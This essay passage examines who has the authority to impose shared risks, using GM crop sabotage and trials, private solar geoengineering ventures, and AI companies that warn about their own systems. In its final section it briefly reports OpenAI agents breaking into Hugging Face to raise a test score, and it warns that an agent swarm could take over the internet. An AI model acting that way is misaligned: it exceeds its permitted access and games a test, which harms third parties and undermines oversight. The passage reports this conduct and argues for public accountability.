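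Prosecutors charged the volunteers with theft and criminal damage. Farmers Weekly's *Jury undecided in Melchett trial* (2000) reported that the defendants admitted the raid but claimed a "lawful excuse", saying they were preventing GM pollen from contaminating organic crops. The Criminal Damage Act 1971 lets people damage property to protect other property if they believe that the other property needs immediate protection and that their methods are reasonable. An honest belief is enough, even if it is unjustified. In that respect, the defence is easier to use than the general necessity defence, which excuses a crime needed to prevent a greater and imminent harm.

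It mattered that the volunteers had aimed to remove the entire crop, because a group that mowed only a token strip for the cameras would have found it hard to argue that it was protecting anyone's crops. *Greenpeace Trial* (2000), in the activist newsletter Earth First! Action Update, called this aim crucial to the defence.

The first trial, in April 2000, lasted 12 days. The jury cleared the defendants of theft but could not agree on criminal damage. At a retrial in September, a second jury deliberated for five hours and acquitted all 28. The Independent said the verdict had "deeply dismayed the GM industry and the Government".

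### What the acquittal settled

Melchett said the verdict "totally vindicates our campaign", according to Greenpeace (2000). But Judge David Mellor had told the first jury that the case was "not about whether GM crops are a good or a bad thing". The acquittal means the second jury was not sure the defendants lacked a lawful excuse. English juries give no reasons, so nobody can tell whether these jurors also approved of the raid.

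An honest but mistaken belief that pollen was about to ruin a neighbour's crop could be enough for an acquittal, but it would not give the person who held it the right to decide, for Brigham and for the public, whether the experiment went ahead. A conviction would not have settled whether the raid was legitimate either. The acquittal also left the law unsettled for the next raid. William Neville, an agricultural lawyer quoted in Farmers Weekly's *GM acquittal 'sets no precedent'*, pointed out that another jury could reach an entirely different decision, and the first jury had already failed to agree about the same raid.

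The court trials do count in Greenpeace's favour on openness to challenge. The volunteers acted under their own names, admitted what they had done and defended it before a jury. A jury could have convicted them, but it could not have authorised the raid, which had already happened.

### A veto over licensed research

Melchett argued that nobody can recover pollen once the wind has carried it into another field, whereas a company can replant a destroyed trial the following year. Judge Warren had reasoned in much the same way when he barred The Progressive from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb.

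The strength of this argument for the raid depends on the crop. Maize has no wild relatives in Britain and its seed rarely survives the winter there, so most of the modified genes that escaped would have ended up in the neighbours' next harvest. An organic farmer might have been unable to sell that harvest as organic, a real loss but one that could have been compensated with money. The argument is stronger for oilseed rape, which can cross with wild plants and whose seed can survive in the soil for years.

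The neighbours' lack of consent is a better objection. Brigham had agreed to the trial and the government had allowed it, but nearby farmers had not agreed to the risk to their crops. They had standing to object, and some might reasonably have wanted an outsider's help. Melchett told Just Food that he had been invited to the meeting in Lyng, but being invited to a meeting did not give him permission to destroy a crop on the village's behalf.

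Opponents also thought that the officials who approved the trials were too close to the industry, which supplied the crops. Friends of the Earth, another environmental group, said that several key ministers were known to favour commercial growing, according to a report reposted in GMWatch's *GM debate results due*. If officials had already made up their minds, the trials could be a way to get the public used to GM crops, and official approval would be weak evidence that anyone had considered the neighbours' interests.

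The main reply is that the trials were supposed to provide the evidence the public needed to decide. Destroying an experiment, unlike blocking a product, also deprives everyone of the results, including other opponents of the technology. If the activists' fears are exaggerated, sabotage can prevent anyone from finding that out, which a petition or a lawsuit usually does not. And if any group may destroy trials it objects to, the most pessimistic group decides which questions scientists may study.

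Activists can answer that an outdoor trial of an organism that spreads is already a small release, so people who demand evidence first are asking the neighbours to run the risk to find out how large it is. Laboratory work can reduce this problem but not remove it, because nobody can measure a crop's effect on farm wildlife in a greenhouse. The case for a trial therefore depends on how much harm it could do compared with what people would learn from it. A few acres of maize could do only limited harm, and the government's programme of trials was very informative.

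### The farm-scale evaluations

The government commissioned the programme, known as the farm-scale evaluations, in 1999. Scientists wanted to learn how the weedkillers used with herbicide-tolerant GM crops would affect wildlife. These crops survive chemicals that kill most other plants, so a farmer can spray a whole field and leave only the crop. *On the rationale and interpretation of the Farm Scale Evaluations* (2003) describes the design. The researchers studied beet, maize, and spring and winter oilseed rape at 60 to 70 sites for each crop. They split each field between a GM and a conventional variety, so that both halves had similar soil, weather and surroundings, and compared the weeds and animals in each half.

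The study's sowings began in 2000, so the raid at Lyng the year before destroyed none of its data. The study also had so many sites that the researchers could have lost a few fields and still reached a result. One raid would therefore do little harm, but Greenpeace's argument about pollen applied to every field of GM maize in the study. If activists had acted on that argument everywhere, the study would have produced no results for maize.

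The researchers published their findings for the spring-sown crops in October 2003. Walgate's *Mixed results in GM crop trial* reported less biodiversity in and around the fields with GM beet and oilseed rape than with the conventional crops, but more with GM maize. The spraying caused these differences, not the inserted genes. According to the Scottish Crop Research Institute, using the GM beet and rape as the companies recommended would speed up the decline of wild plants on arable land. Insects feed on those plants and birds eat their seeds.

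Critics objected to the maize result because most of the conventional maize had been treated with atrazine, a harsh weedkiller that the European Union was about to withdraw. Some of the researchers later concluded, in a 2004 analysis in Nature, that the ban would reduce but not eliminate the advantage of GM maize.

These results weaken the claim that the trials were a formality on the way to approval. Two of the three crops did badly in an experiment that the government funded and in which the companies advised on weedkiller use. GMWatch's *No wonder Monsanto is leaving the country* (2003) reposted a Guardian report that both crops faced a ban across Europe. In March 2004, the British government opposed growing the GM beet and rape and approved the maize with conditions. A few weeks later, Bayer, which by then owned the maize, dropped its plans to sell it in Britain.

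Greenpeace welcomed the findings and said in *UK research confirms that GM crops will harm the environment* (2003) that they substantiated its warnings. A group can consistently oppose an experiment as too risky and then use its results. But the evidence against beet and rape existed only because nobody had destroyed enough of the fields to stop the trials, and the crop that did best was maize, which Greenpeace had cut down at Lyng. The evaluations did not settle Melchett's original complaint, because comparing weeds and insects does little to show whether an organic farmer should have to accept GM pollen.

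### The public debate of 2003

The government also sponsored a national debate called GM Nation? and promised to take ordinary people's views into account when it decided whether to allow commercial growing. Public events ran from 3 June to 18 July 2003. People returned about 37,000 feedback forms, according to The Open University. The steering committee wrote that the mood "ranged from caution to doubt, through suspicion and scepticism, to hostility and rejection".

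Anyone could attend a meeting or fill in a form, so people who already cared about GM crops were much more likely to take part. The organisers had expected this, so they also set up ten focus groups, each meeting twice, that excluded people who had been significantly involved in the controversy before. Ten groups can show how people reason about an unfamiliar subject, but they are too few to measure national opinion.

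Independent evaluators spent 12 months collecting data on the exercise and concluded that it had overestimated the strength of anti-GM feeling (FoodNavigator, *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report*, 2004). Neither Greenpeace nor the government could therefore treat 37,000 forms as the country's view, though the finding doesn't mean that most people wanted GM crops.

A parliamentary committee was harsher in *Conduct of the GM public debate* (2003), calling the exercise an opportunity missed because it had failed to engage people beyond a self-selecting group. The committee blamed the government for providing too little money and setting an "absurdly tight deadline". It also complained that information meant for the debate had come out too late. The farm-scale results appeared almost three months after the last public events.

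That timing weakens the best reply to the activists, because officials had defended the trials as a source of evidence for a public decision and then held the public debate before the evidence was ready. This was a good reason to demand a second debate or a later deadline, but not to destroy trials, because people would then have had no results to discuss, even later.

### The Rothamsted wheat trial

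In 2012, scientists at Rothamsted Research, a publicly funded institute in Hertfordshire, were growing wheat they had engineered to give off a smell that aphids release when in danger. They hoped the smell would drive the insects away and reduce the need for insecticides. A group called Take the Flour Back announced it would remove the wheat on 27 May.

The scientists published an open letter and a video asking the protesters to leave the trial alone and talk to them instead. An intruder damaged part of the site a week before the protest. A few hundred people came to the protest, and the police kept them away from the crop. The trial survived, although protecting it cost more than the research.

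The team published its results in Scientific Reports in 2015. The wheat had repelled aphids in the laboratory, but in the field the researchers found no fewer aphids on it than on ordinary wheat. The insects may have learned to ignore the smell because the plants gave it off all the time, while aphids release it in short bursts.

The completed trial gave opponents a stronger argument against growing this wheat than destroying the trial would have. If the protesters had succeeded, supporters could have kept citing the promising laboratory work, while opponents would have had only their suspicions. The scientists also published the result even though it disappointed them, which supports their claim that they were testing an idea and not just advertising a product.

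The scientists made the appeal only after the government had approved the trial, and it did not give the neighbours a vote. But the scientists explained their reasons in public and offered to discuss them, which made it harder for the protesters to claim that destruction was a last resort.

### Golden Rice in the Philippines

Golden Rice contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The International Rice Research Institute and the Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice), a government body, developed it to reduce vitamin A deficiency. According to World Health Organization figures cited in TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears*, the deficiency blinds up to 500,000 children a year, and half of them die within 12 months of losing their sight. Those figures don't measure how many children the rice would save.

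In August 2013, protesters broke into a trial field in the Bicol region and uprooted the plants. Simon Chua, a farmer from a local anti-GM group, later linked the attack to the opponents' success in court. In Solidagro's *International Day of Action against Golden Rice* (2024), he described the day "we decided to take this matter into our own hands" and said that Filipino farmers knew what was best for their farms and food system.

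Chua has a more direct stake than most campaigners, because rice farmers would have to live with any contamination or lost markets. But other farmers might want to grow the rice, and the children it is meant to help are affected too. Under the all-affected principle, he is entitled to a say in the decision but not to make it for everyone affected.

The opponents then used a legal procedure open to both sides. In October 2022, the farmers' network MASIPAG, Greenpeace Southeast Asia and others asked the Supreme Court for a writ of kalikasan, a remedy that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. The court issued the writ in April 2023 and sent the case to the Court of Appeals to hear evidence. On 17 April 2024, according to the Philippine Daily Inquirer, the appeals court revoked the permits for Golden Rice and an insect-resistant eggplant. It blocked commercial growing until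 government agencies submitted proof of safety and complied with all legal requirements. In August, it modified its ruling but kept the ban on both crops.

A lawsuit can stop a crop as effectively as a crowd can, but it gives the crop's developers a chance to defend their work. PhilRice could present its evidence in court, learn the judges' reasons and appeal to the Supreme Court, as it did. The researchers whose plants the crowd pulled up in 2013 had no such chance. The opponents also had reason to question who had judged the rice safe, because the bureau that issued the permit and the institute that developed the crop both came under the Department of Agriculture.

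The appeals court's reasoning is open to the objection about lost evidence, though. The judges relied on the lack of "full scientific certainty", which no trials could provide. Their order also covered field testing, according to the Philippine News Agency's *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant* (2024), so it could make the proof they wanted harder to obtain. A ban that ends when researchers meet a stated, achievable standard would better fit the purpose of a precaution.

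In December 2025, the Supreme Court was still reviewing the case and the ban remained in force, according to a United States government document cited in Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). On 27 April 2026, regulators approved commercial growing of another GM crop, a rice high in iron and zinc, according to PhilRice (2026). Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* reported that MASIPAG called in June for an immediate suspension and the release of all the biosafety documents.

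Supporters of the technology have also been trying to influence the courts. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) describes a two-day event on crop biotechnology that began on 30 September 2026 and included representatives of the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeals. ISAAA, which promotes biotech crops, organised it with the industry association CropLife Philippines. According to Domingo's *SC reverses ruling on Bt 'talong' tests*, both had been parties in an earlier Supreme Court case over field tests of the GM eggplant. Judges need to understand the science, but opponents who have given up sabotage for litigation could fairly ask for a neutral organisation to host such events.

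## Companies that want to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight

A company that cools the Earth cannot confine the effect to its customers. The leading proposal is stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft or balloons would release fine particles in the upper atmosphere. As Horton (2024) explains in *Solar Geoengineering Landscape Analysis*, the particles would reflect a small fraction of sunlight back into space and offset part of global warming. Large volcanic eruptions have a similar effect. Scientists think the plumes from the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines temporarily lowered global temperatures by about 0.5°C.

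Winds in the stratosphere spread the particles around the world, so no country can limit the cooling to its own territory. Lazard (2026) reports in *Planetary Power* that temperatures could begin to fall within months, but that the cooling would be uneven and would change rainfall. Climate models give conflicting predictions about whether some regions would get more rain or less. The particles would not reduce carbon dioxide, which would continue to build up in the air and acidify the oceans.

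Sulphur particles fall out of the stratosphere within about two years, according to the Climate Systems Engineering Initiative's *Reflecting Sunlight May Be More Cost-Effective Than Cutting Methane* (2026), so somebody would have to keep spraying. If the spraying stopped abruptly while emissions were still high, the warming it had masked would return quickly, which researchers call termination shock. Slashdot's *Solar Geoengineering in Wrong Hands Could Wreak Climate Havoc, Scientists Warn* relays an estimate of 1–2°C of warming within a couple of decades, which would give people and ecosystems little time to adapt. CleanTechnica's *Termination Shock* (2026) reports a June 2026 warning from four climate scientists that a programme, once begun, would have to continue for a century or more.

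Mihara notes that, until recently, nonprofits and public institutions carried out most of the research. Two start-ups have since entered the field. One launched balloons without asking anyone, and the other says governments should decide.

### Make Sunsets and its cooling credits

In April 2022, the American entrepreneur Luke Iseman launched at least two balloons in the Mexican state of Baja California. They may have released sulphur in the stratosphere, according to the climate economist Gernot Wagner, who calls this premature deployment rather than research. Iseman later said he did not know what happened to the balloons. He and Andrew Song founded the company Make Sunsets the same year with venture capital. In January 2023, the Mexican government complained that nobody had consulted it or the local communities, and announced that it would ban such experiments. Make Sunsets moved its launches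 to Nevada and California.

The founders fill weather balloons with helium and sulphur dioxide, which escapes when the balloons burst. A reporter who watched a launch for a story carried by Michigan Public (2024) began to cough when some of the gas leaked, and Iseman said with a laugh, "Just don't breathe."

Customers pay between $1 and $5 for a "cooling credit", which represents one gram of sulphur dioxide. The company claims that each gram offsets the warming from a ton of carbon dioxide for a year. Much of that carbon dioxide will stay in the air for centuries, so a customer who wanted to cancel its effect would have to buy a new credit every year. Marcus reports in *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun* that the European Commission's chief scientific advisers have recommended against such credits.

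Marcus also gives the company's own count of 213 balloons and 207,007 credits, which comes to about 207 kilograms of sulphur dioxide. Pinatubo released roughly 15 million tons, about 70 million times as much. Nobody has shown that the balloons measurably changed the temperature anywhere.

This makes the company harmless to the climate so far, but it is an awkward defence for a business that sells cooling. Either its customers are paying for nothing, or the credits work as advertised and Make Sunsets is changing a climate that belongs to everyone, on the authority of its founders and the more than 870 customers counted in SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments*. The company would also need to release far more sulphur to achieve its purpose, and it has not said whose permission it would seek first.

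Iseman says that, as far as he can tell, his launches in Mexico complied with the regulations. He may be right, but that would show only that the launches were lawful. The company does better on publicity, since it publishes its monthly accounts and reports its launches every year to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, a US government agency. Its releases are also easy to reverse at their present scale, because the particles soon fall and there are too few of them for their loss to cause a termination shock.

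The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) demanded information from Make Sunsets in April 2025. The company replied with help from two former EPA lawyers and told its newsletter readers, "We predict they'll stay out of our way," according to Green Prophet. Green Prophet's *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (2026) found no public record, as of 2 December 2026, of a federal order to shut the company down. Make Sunsets had $527,318 left, enough for about 13 months, so a lack of money may limit it sooner than the law does.

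### Stardust's promise to wait

Yanai Yedvab and Amyad Spector, nuclear physicists who had worked for the Israeli government, founded Stardust Solutions in 2023 with the particle physicist Eli Waxman. The company has raised $75 million, including a $60 million round in 2025. *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (Green Prophet, 2026) describes a plan to sell engineered particles together with equipment to disperse them from aircraft and instruments to monitor them. *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company still wanted governments as its customers.

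Yedvab told Marcus that deployment decisions are "solely for governments", including whether to deploy at all. If he keeps to this, Stardust will not start large-scale deployment on its own authority, unlike Make Sunsets, which already acts on its own on a small scale. But his promise covers only deployment, and the company has been less clear about experiments.

In 2025, Politico reported on a 2023 pitch deck in which Stardust told investors that it had already tested particles outdoors at low altitude. The public had not known about these tests. The company told the information service SRM360 that they were "measurement equipment system checks" with commercially available materials, such as the white smoke used in air shows, and did not count as outdoor experiments. SRM360's *Stardust* still lists them as an experiment because the company tested equipment outdoors and appeared to be working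 towards deployment.

Later reports described a different test, in which a modified jet would fly at about 18 kilometres, draw in stratospheric air and expose the particles to it inside the aircraft, without releasing any. In March 2026, IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) said that outdoor experiments could begin the following month. SRM360 records no such flight and cites later reporting that the company has no current plans for outdoor tests. Having no current plans is weaker than committing to wait for rules, and the company could change its plans without breaking its promise about deployment.

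On 3 April 2026, Stardust announced that it had published its guiding principles and proposed safety requirements. In *Update from Stardust* (2026), a statement circulated by Geoengineering News, the company invited the public to hold it to them. Shuchi Talati, who runs a nonprofit on the governance of solar geoengineering, replied in SRM360's *Stardust Publishes New Details on Its Climate Cooling Plans* that the principles were broad, the company had written them itself and nobody independent could verify them. She also said that a company cannot claim to be transparent while it keeps its particle secret.

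Stardust partly answered her in May, when it revealed that the particles are spheres of amorphous silica half a micron wide. Before that, it had required scientists who wanted to study its technology to sign nondisclosure agreements, according to E&E News' *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed*. Other scientists can now check whether silica behaves as the company claims. Her other objection still stands, because nobody outside Stardust can enforce its principles. In 2024, Janos Pasztor, a former head of a climate governance initiative, wrote a report that the company endorsed. He now says the endorsement is meaningless unless Stardust acts on the report's recommendations.

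### Three countries and one thermostat

Cutting emissions has a free-rider problem, since each country would like the others to bear the cost. In a 2015 paper, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that cooling the planet has the opposite problem, which he called the free-driver problem. If cooling is cheap enough for one country to do alone, the country that wants the most will impose that much on everyone else.

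Suppose three countries want 0, 1 and 2 degrees of cooling. The first fears for its monsoon, and the third has deadly heatwaves. If each can act alone, the third will spray until the planet has cooled by 2 degrees. The second then has no need to spray, and the first can't avoid the cooling unless it has a way to warm the planet again.

Whether this result is bad overall depends on how harmful too much cooling is compared with too little. Each entry in the table is the total loss for all three countries. A country loses one unit for each degree of cooling below what it wants. For each degree above, it loses one unit in the middle column and three in the last.

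| Cooling | Total loss if both errors are equally bad | Total loss if too much is three times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 3 | 3 |
| 1 degree | 2 | 4 |
| 2 degrees | 3 | 9 |

If too much cooling is as bad as too little, 1 degree of cooling is best. If too much is three times as bad, no cooling is best. The third country would still choose 2 degrees, which would triple the total loss.

Weitzman proposed that countries vote on each degree of cooling, with the required majority based on the harm from too much and too little cooling. Suppose a degree too much does a country harm *a* and a degree too little does it harm *b*. Another degree of cooling then prevents harm *b* in each country that wants it and causes harm *a* in each that doesn't, so the countries should add it only if the share in favour is larger than *a*/(*a* + *b*). If the harms are equal, this is a simple majority, so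 the first degree passes with two of the three votes and the second fails with one. If too much cooling is three times as bad, the required share rises to 75%, and the first degree fails too. The rule gives the best result in both columns.

The free-driver problem resembles the unilateralist's curse, but it can arise without anyone making a mistake. These three countries could agree on every fact about the climate and still want different temperatures. Discussion will not remove that conflict of interest, so they need a rule for deciding and a way to make the third country obey it. Weitzman's rule also gives each country one vote, whatever its population, which fits poorly with the all-affected principle.

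### Could anyone do it alone?

The free-driver problem arises only if cooling is cheap and nobody can stop whoever does it. In a 2011 article on "the myth of unilateralism", Joshua Horton argued that states would have strong reasons to cooperate, because uncoordinated programmes would interfere with one another and other countries could retaliate against a state that sprayed despite their objections.

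In *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) later considered a programme to cool the planet by 1°C by mid-century, which would take a hundred or more specialised aircraft. They estimated that ten states would be technically capable of this, but that only the United States and China could do it against strong opposition, because any other country would be too vulnerable to outside pressure.

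The costs also rule out most private actors. Wake Smith, one of the three, estimated that an earlier proposal to cool the poles would need about $15 billion to cover the South Pole, including two new airports, and concluded that only the largest economies could afford the scheme (Harvard Magazine, 2024). Stardust's $75 million is half a percent of the $15 billion. *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (Salata Institute, 2026) reports a Harvard researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the global temperature. Cooling would cost billions of dollars a year, which is cheap only compared with the trillions it would cost to cut emissions.

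Reynolds and Wagner's *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering* describes how environmental groups and other non-state actors could each launch small high-altitude balloons, without needing a fleet of aircraft. People already pay Make Sunsets to launch such balloons, but the scale is far too small to matter for the climate. Each balloon has carried a little under a kilogram of sulphur dioxide, so lifting a million tons a year would take about a billion balloons.

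A private company is therefore unlikely to cool the planet against the world's wishes, but it could make cooling easier for a state that wants to do it. The limit of ten countries reflects how hard it is to build and run the system that Stardust hopes to sell. A buyer would still need the aircraft and the power to withstand other countries' anger, so the list might not grow much, but the countries already on it could act sooner.

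### Experiments that asked and experiments that didn't

An experiment too small to change the climate needs less authority than a programme that would, but philosophers disagree about how much less. In 2009, David Morrow, Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer proposed principles based on the ethics of medical research. Under these, scientists should first obtain the global public's consent through its governments. They should also seek a favourable balance of risks and benefits, distribute both fairly, and make each experiment no larger or longer than needed to test its hypothesis. In a 2013 chapter, Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer asked what would make decisions about such experiments politically legitimate.

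Stephen Gardiner and Augustin Fragnière's Tollgate Principles of 2018 are more demanding. They require decisions to be made by bodies that represent the global public, future generations and the natural world, after notifying and consulting the people materially affected. No such body exists. A strict reading would forbid even trivial experiments until one is created, so it matters what the early experiments would have done.

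Harvard researchers planned to release up to two kilograms of calcium carbonate from a balloon and measure how the particles behaved, in a project called the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx). The first flight, planned for 2021 in northern Sweden, would have tested the equipment without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected that the project conflicted with their view of humanity's relation to the Earth and did not address the causes of climate change. Swedish environmental groups also objected.

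Harvard had set up an independent advisory committee, which recommended postponing the flight until the team had consulted the Swedish public. The state-owned Swedish Space Corporation withdrew from the launch, though Magzter's *The Unscientific Panic Over Solar Geoengineering* attributes the cancellation to the Swedish government. Harvard ended the project in 2024 without making the flight.

A flight that released nothing posed no physical risk to the Saami. Katharine Ricke, a climate scientist, gives a better explanation for their concern in Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024), where she says that people are anxious about what such experiments "will lead to next and next and next". This anxiety is a good reason to let people question a research programme before its first flight, but a weaker reason to stop the flight, because somebody could still refuse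 the next step with better information.

The test at Alameda, California, used a different method, which aims to brighten low clouds over the sea. In April 2024, researchers from the University of Washington began spraying sea salt particles from the deck of a decommissioned aircraft carrier. Residents complained that nobody had consulted them. The city halted the work, and its council voted in June not to let it resume, although the city's own consultants had found no measurable health risk. The council answered to the people who would breathe the spray, so it had a better claim to decide than the researchers did, even if its decision was overcautious.

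In 2012, the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation dumped about 100 tons of iron sulphate in the Pacific off Canada's Haida Gwaii islands. It hoped the iron would feed a bloom of plankton, which would feed salmon and absorb carbon that the company could sell as credits. The village of Old Massett had voted to fund the project. But the president of the Haida Nation said the villagers had voted for what they were told was a salmon project, and would have refused if they had known about the possible harm. Even a well-informed village could not have consented for everyone else who depends on that part of the ocean.

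SCoPEx had an advisory committee and published its plans, but it never flew. Make Sunsets asked nobody for permission and has released about a hundred times as much material as the largest SCoPEx flight would have. These outcomes reward the wrong behaviour. If asking for permission mainly gives opponents a chance to refuse, only the researchers who ask will stop. A fairer system would have to cover companies that would rather not ask. It would require every project, however small, to publish its plans and submit to independent review, and it would require consent from more people as the physical effects grow.

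### What the law forbids

No treaty bans solar geoengineering. In 2010, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments to prevent geoengineering that may affect biodiversity until there is an adequate scientific basis for it and effective regulation. They exempted small studies in a controlled setting that researchers need for specific data and have assessed beforehand. Campaigners call the decision a de facto moratorium, but it is not binding, and the United States never joined the convention. In 2013, after the iron dumping, the parties to a separate treaty on pollution at sea adopted an amendment to regulate geoengineering in the ocean.

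According to Lazard, the UN Environment Assembly has considered two resolutions on reflecting sunlight and adopted neither. *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (April'2026)* reports that the Council of the European Union called in 2026 for a moratorium on deployment that would not cover research (Geoengineering News, 2026).

The United States has no federal law specifically on solar geoengineering, though the EPA has been examining whether its existing powers would let it stop launches. Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida have passed bans, partly influenced by a conspiracy theory that aircraft secretly spray the public with toxins. Tennessee's law prohibits releasing chemicals in the state to affect the temperature, the weather or sunlight, and sets no minimum amount.

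False beliefs among some legislators don't make these laws illegitimate, because an elected legislature still has the right to decide. The laws' weakness is that they apply only within the state that passes them. Tennessee can forbid launches on its own territory, but it cannot keep out particles released over California, and any large programme would affect its residents too.

### Could democracies run it?

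In 2013, Bronislaw Szerszynski and four colleagues argued that solar geoengineering and democracy "won't mix". They reasoned that nobody could opt out of the altered climate, and that experts would have to run the system for generations under central control, which would concentrate power and favour authoritarian government. They also doubted that democratic institutions could cope with the conflicts that would arise because nobody could predict the regional effects well or prove what had caused a particular drought.

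Horton and six co-authors replied in 2018 that a technology has no built-in politics. Democracies already make decisions that individuals cannot opt out of, and they rely on experts in many fields without surrendering power to them. Horton and his co-authors claimed only that a cooling programme could be democratic, not that it probably would be.

Horton and his co-authors are right about opting out, since no citizen can opt out of national defence or interest rates, and people accept this partly because they can vote out the government. Voting offers less protection across borders, because a farmer in Mali cannot vote out an American president whose programme changes the rains. Voters can also normally reverse a policy they regret, but a government elected to end a long-running cooling programme would have to wind it down over decades to avoid termination shock. The critics' case is stronger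 on this point than on expertise or central control, and it applies even to a programme that every country approved at the start.

### Preparing an option

Stardust says that it is only preparing an option. Yedvab told Marcus that it would be "irresponsible not to do the work now", because governments might need the technology in ten years and find that nobody has finished developing it. The argument has some force. Keith Shine, who led a Royal Society report on the subject, says in a CleanTechnica article (2025) that people may one day judge the risks of solar geoengineering to be less severe than those of unchecked warming. A government that made this judgment without earlier research might turn to sulphur, which can damage the ozone layer, and have poor instruments for tracking the results. *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (2026), which Spector wrote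 with three co-authors, argues that engineered particles can help build the measurement tools that any decision would need.

Information of this kind can lead a government to say no. But Stardust plans to earn its money from contracts to make, disperse and monitor the particles, so it has a financial reason to prefer a yes and to lobby for one. Mary Church of the Center for International Environmental Law was among those who attacked its plans when it announced the $60 million. David Keith, who favours research and helped to lead SCoPEx, also criticised the company in "Stardust is tackling the wrong problem with the wrong structure". Opponents of the technology were less surprised by the company's plans. Hulme, in *Solar geoengineering for profit*, asks why the technology's advocates had not foreseen them.

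Stardust can also influence governments before it sells them anything. Its 14-page white paper proposes safety standards for the whole field (E&E News, *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules*). Some are sensible, such as using materials that are safe for people and the environment. But Stardust developed its particles with the same requirements in mind, so a regulator that adopted its standards might favour its product without meaning to. Patents would add to this advantage. Once a programme was under way, the supplier would also have unusual bargaining power, because stopping suddenly would be dangerous and its customers could not let a contract lapse while they looked for another supplier.

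Defenders of Stardust could reply that if it stopped, someone less careful would take its place, as AI companies say about their competitors. The British government has weakened that reply by funding an alternative. Its Advanced Research and Invention Agency has a programme of about $75 million, the same amount Stardust has raised, for academic projects and small outdoor experiments. Public money does not solve every problem, since the agency is accountable to British voters and the technology would affect people everywhere. But its researchers do not depend on selling the technology, so private development is hard to defend as a last resort.

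The people developing these options are also still deciding among themselves what to offer. More than 250 of them met at a summit in Reykjavik in October 2026. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes the summit as deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. Researchers need private conversations, but by choosing which methods to develop, they will narrow the options governments have later.

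A promise to sell only to governments also does not specify how many of them must agree. If the United States or China bought the system and used it alone, Stardust would have kept its promise, but the free-driver problem would remain. The company has at least considered this problem, since one of the papers listed in *Stardust has disclosed details of the materials it wants to sprinkle* (2026) discusses technical building blocks for coordination among several states. A binding commitment to supply only a coalition that included the countries most exposed to changes in rainfall would go further, though Stardust would lose some of its most likely customers.

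## AI companies that build systems they call dangerous

The leading AI companies already sell their systems, and their chief executives say that more powerful versions could cause a catastrophe. No electorate has voted on whether those versions should exist. Stardust, by contrast, is still developing its system and says that only governments should decide to use it.

### A decade of warnings

Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and he helped found OpenAI that December. Elon Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, then launched his own AI company, xAI, in July. Between the letter and the launch, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction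 from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The warnings became more specific in 2026. In January, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei saw a "real danger" of superhuman intelligence causing civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman then said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development," according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

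Readers disagree about how seriously to take him. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026), a newsletter essay, lists interpretations ranging from a marketing ploy before Anthropic sold shares to the public to a plan that is far too lax. Neither interpretation helps the companies much, because they are knowingly exposing everyone to the danger if their warnings are sincere, and exaggerated warnings would mislead the people whose consent they would need.

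Amodei sees no contradiction in warning about AI and building it. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also argues that not building AI could leave authoritarian powers in control of it. These are serious reasons to want the technology, but they don't explain why he and a few competitors should be allowed to decide for everyone else.

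### The case for a public decision

Seth Lazar, whose account of power distinguishes good ends from proper procedures and proper authority, addressed this question with Alex Pascal, a former White House adviser, in *AGI and Democracy*, an essay written in early 2024. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do any cognitive task at least as well as the median human. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every domain.

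Lazar and Pascal argue that AGI could disrupt economies, politics and culture more than any earlier invention, so it would profoundly affect everyone's life. In a democracy the people are sovereign, and citizens should govern together as equals, at least through their representatives. AGI is not inevitable, so building it is a choice, and at present a few people at very few companies are making it. Some of these companies have unusual boards that are supposed to serve the public interest, but Lazar and Pascal argue that no board can adequately represent all the societies that AGI would transform.

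Lazar and Pascal conclude that safety rules are necessary but not enough, because a rule that requires companies to test their models assumes that the companies will build them. They argue that democracies should first decide whether they want AGI at all. As evidence that a society can refuse a technology, they point to human cloning, which governments have slowed or stopped. The example shows that refusal is possible, but not that it would be as easy with AI, because cloning a person never offered comparable profits or military advantages.

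The argument would apply even if AI posed no risk of catastrophe. A safe and obedient AGI would probably still be better than people at designing and enforcing rules, so clubs, workplaces and government agencies would be tempted to let it govern. Later they might let it set their priorities too. Lazar and Pascal doubt that human supervisors would prevent this, since experience with automation suggests that people who oversee a machine often fail to use the controls they have.

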